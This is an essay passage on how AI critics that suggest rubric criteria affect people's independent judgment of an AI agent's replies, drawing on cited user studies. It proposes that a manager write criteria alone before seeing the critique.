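There is much less evidence on whether people can tell which of their preferences came from an AI critic. Schroeder and colleagues' participants felt more confident when they had suggestions, but that doesn't show they forgot which labels had been suggested. Criteria drift makes the question harder, because people who are still working out what they want have no settled preference to compare with a suggestion. A simple test would be to have people write some criteria alone and choose others from a model's list, then ask them a month later which ones they had written.

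The argument may not depend on this premise. One group in Schroeder and colleagues' study knew that its suggestions came from AI and still adopted more than 80% of them. People can know where a criterion came from and still adopt it because it looks reasonable.

### A critic that reminds the author

But an author working alone also forgets things, and a rubric that omits passwords is a poor check even if its author wrote it independently. One EvalGen user described getting "writer's block" when trying to think of checks. A participant in the rubric experiment said they would not have noticed that two criteria overlapped without the feedback. In Saunders and colleagues' study, people missed many flaws until a model pointed them out.

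The reply is right as long as people add the critic's suggestions to their own list. In the example of the ten mistakes, a manager who kept the original five criteria and added the model's seven would have a rubric that covered nine of the ten. The damage comes when people replace their own list with the critic's, or never write their own. None of these studies counted how many of their own criteria people dropped, or never thought of, because suggestions were available. Schroeder and colleagues' overlap figures have the same limit, since they count the model's labels that people adopted but not the labels people gave up.

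The form of the critique probably matters too. A tool could add the line "the reply protects sensitive information" to the manager's rubric, or it could show the manager a reply that repeats a customer's password and ask whether it is acceptable. The second approach leaves the manager to write the criterion, just as Zhang and colleagues' conflicting requests would leave a specification's writers to decide which principle should take priority. The manager would still depend partly on the model to come up with cases, and any it misses would have to come from real outputs and customers' complaints.

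A company could get most of the benefit of a critic without losing the independent check. The manager would first read some of the agent's replies and write criteria alone, then see the critique and revise. The company would keep both versions and sometimes judge the agent by the first one. The first versions would also show what the manager can do without help. If they cover more over the months, the manager is probably learning from the critique. Shorter and vaguer first versions may mean the manager has started relying on the tool to think of criteria.
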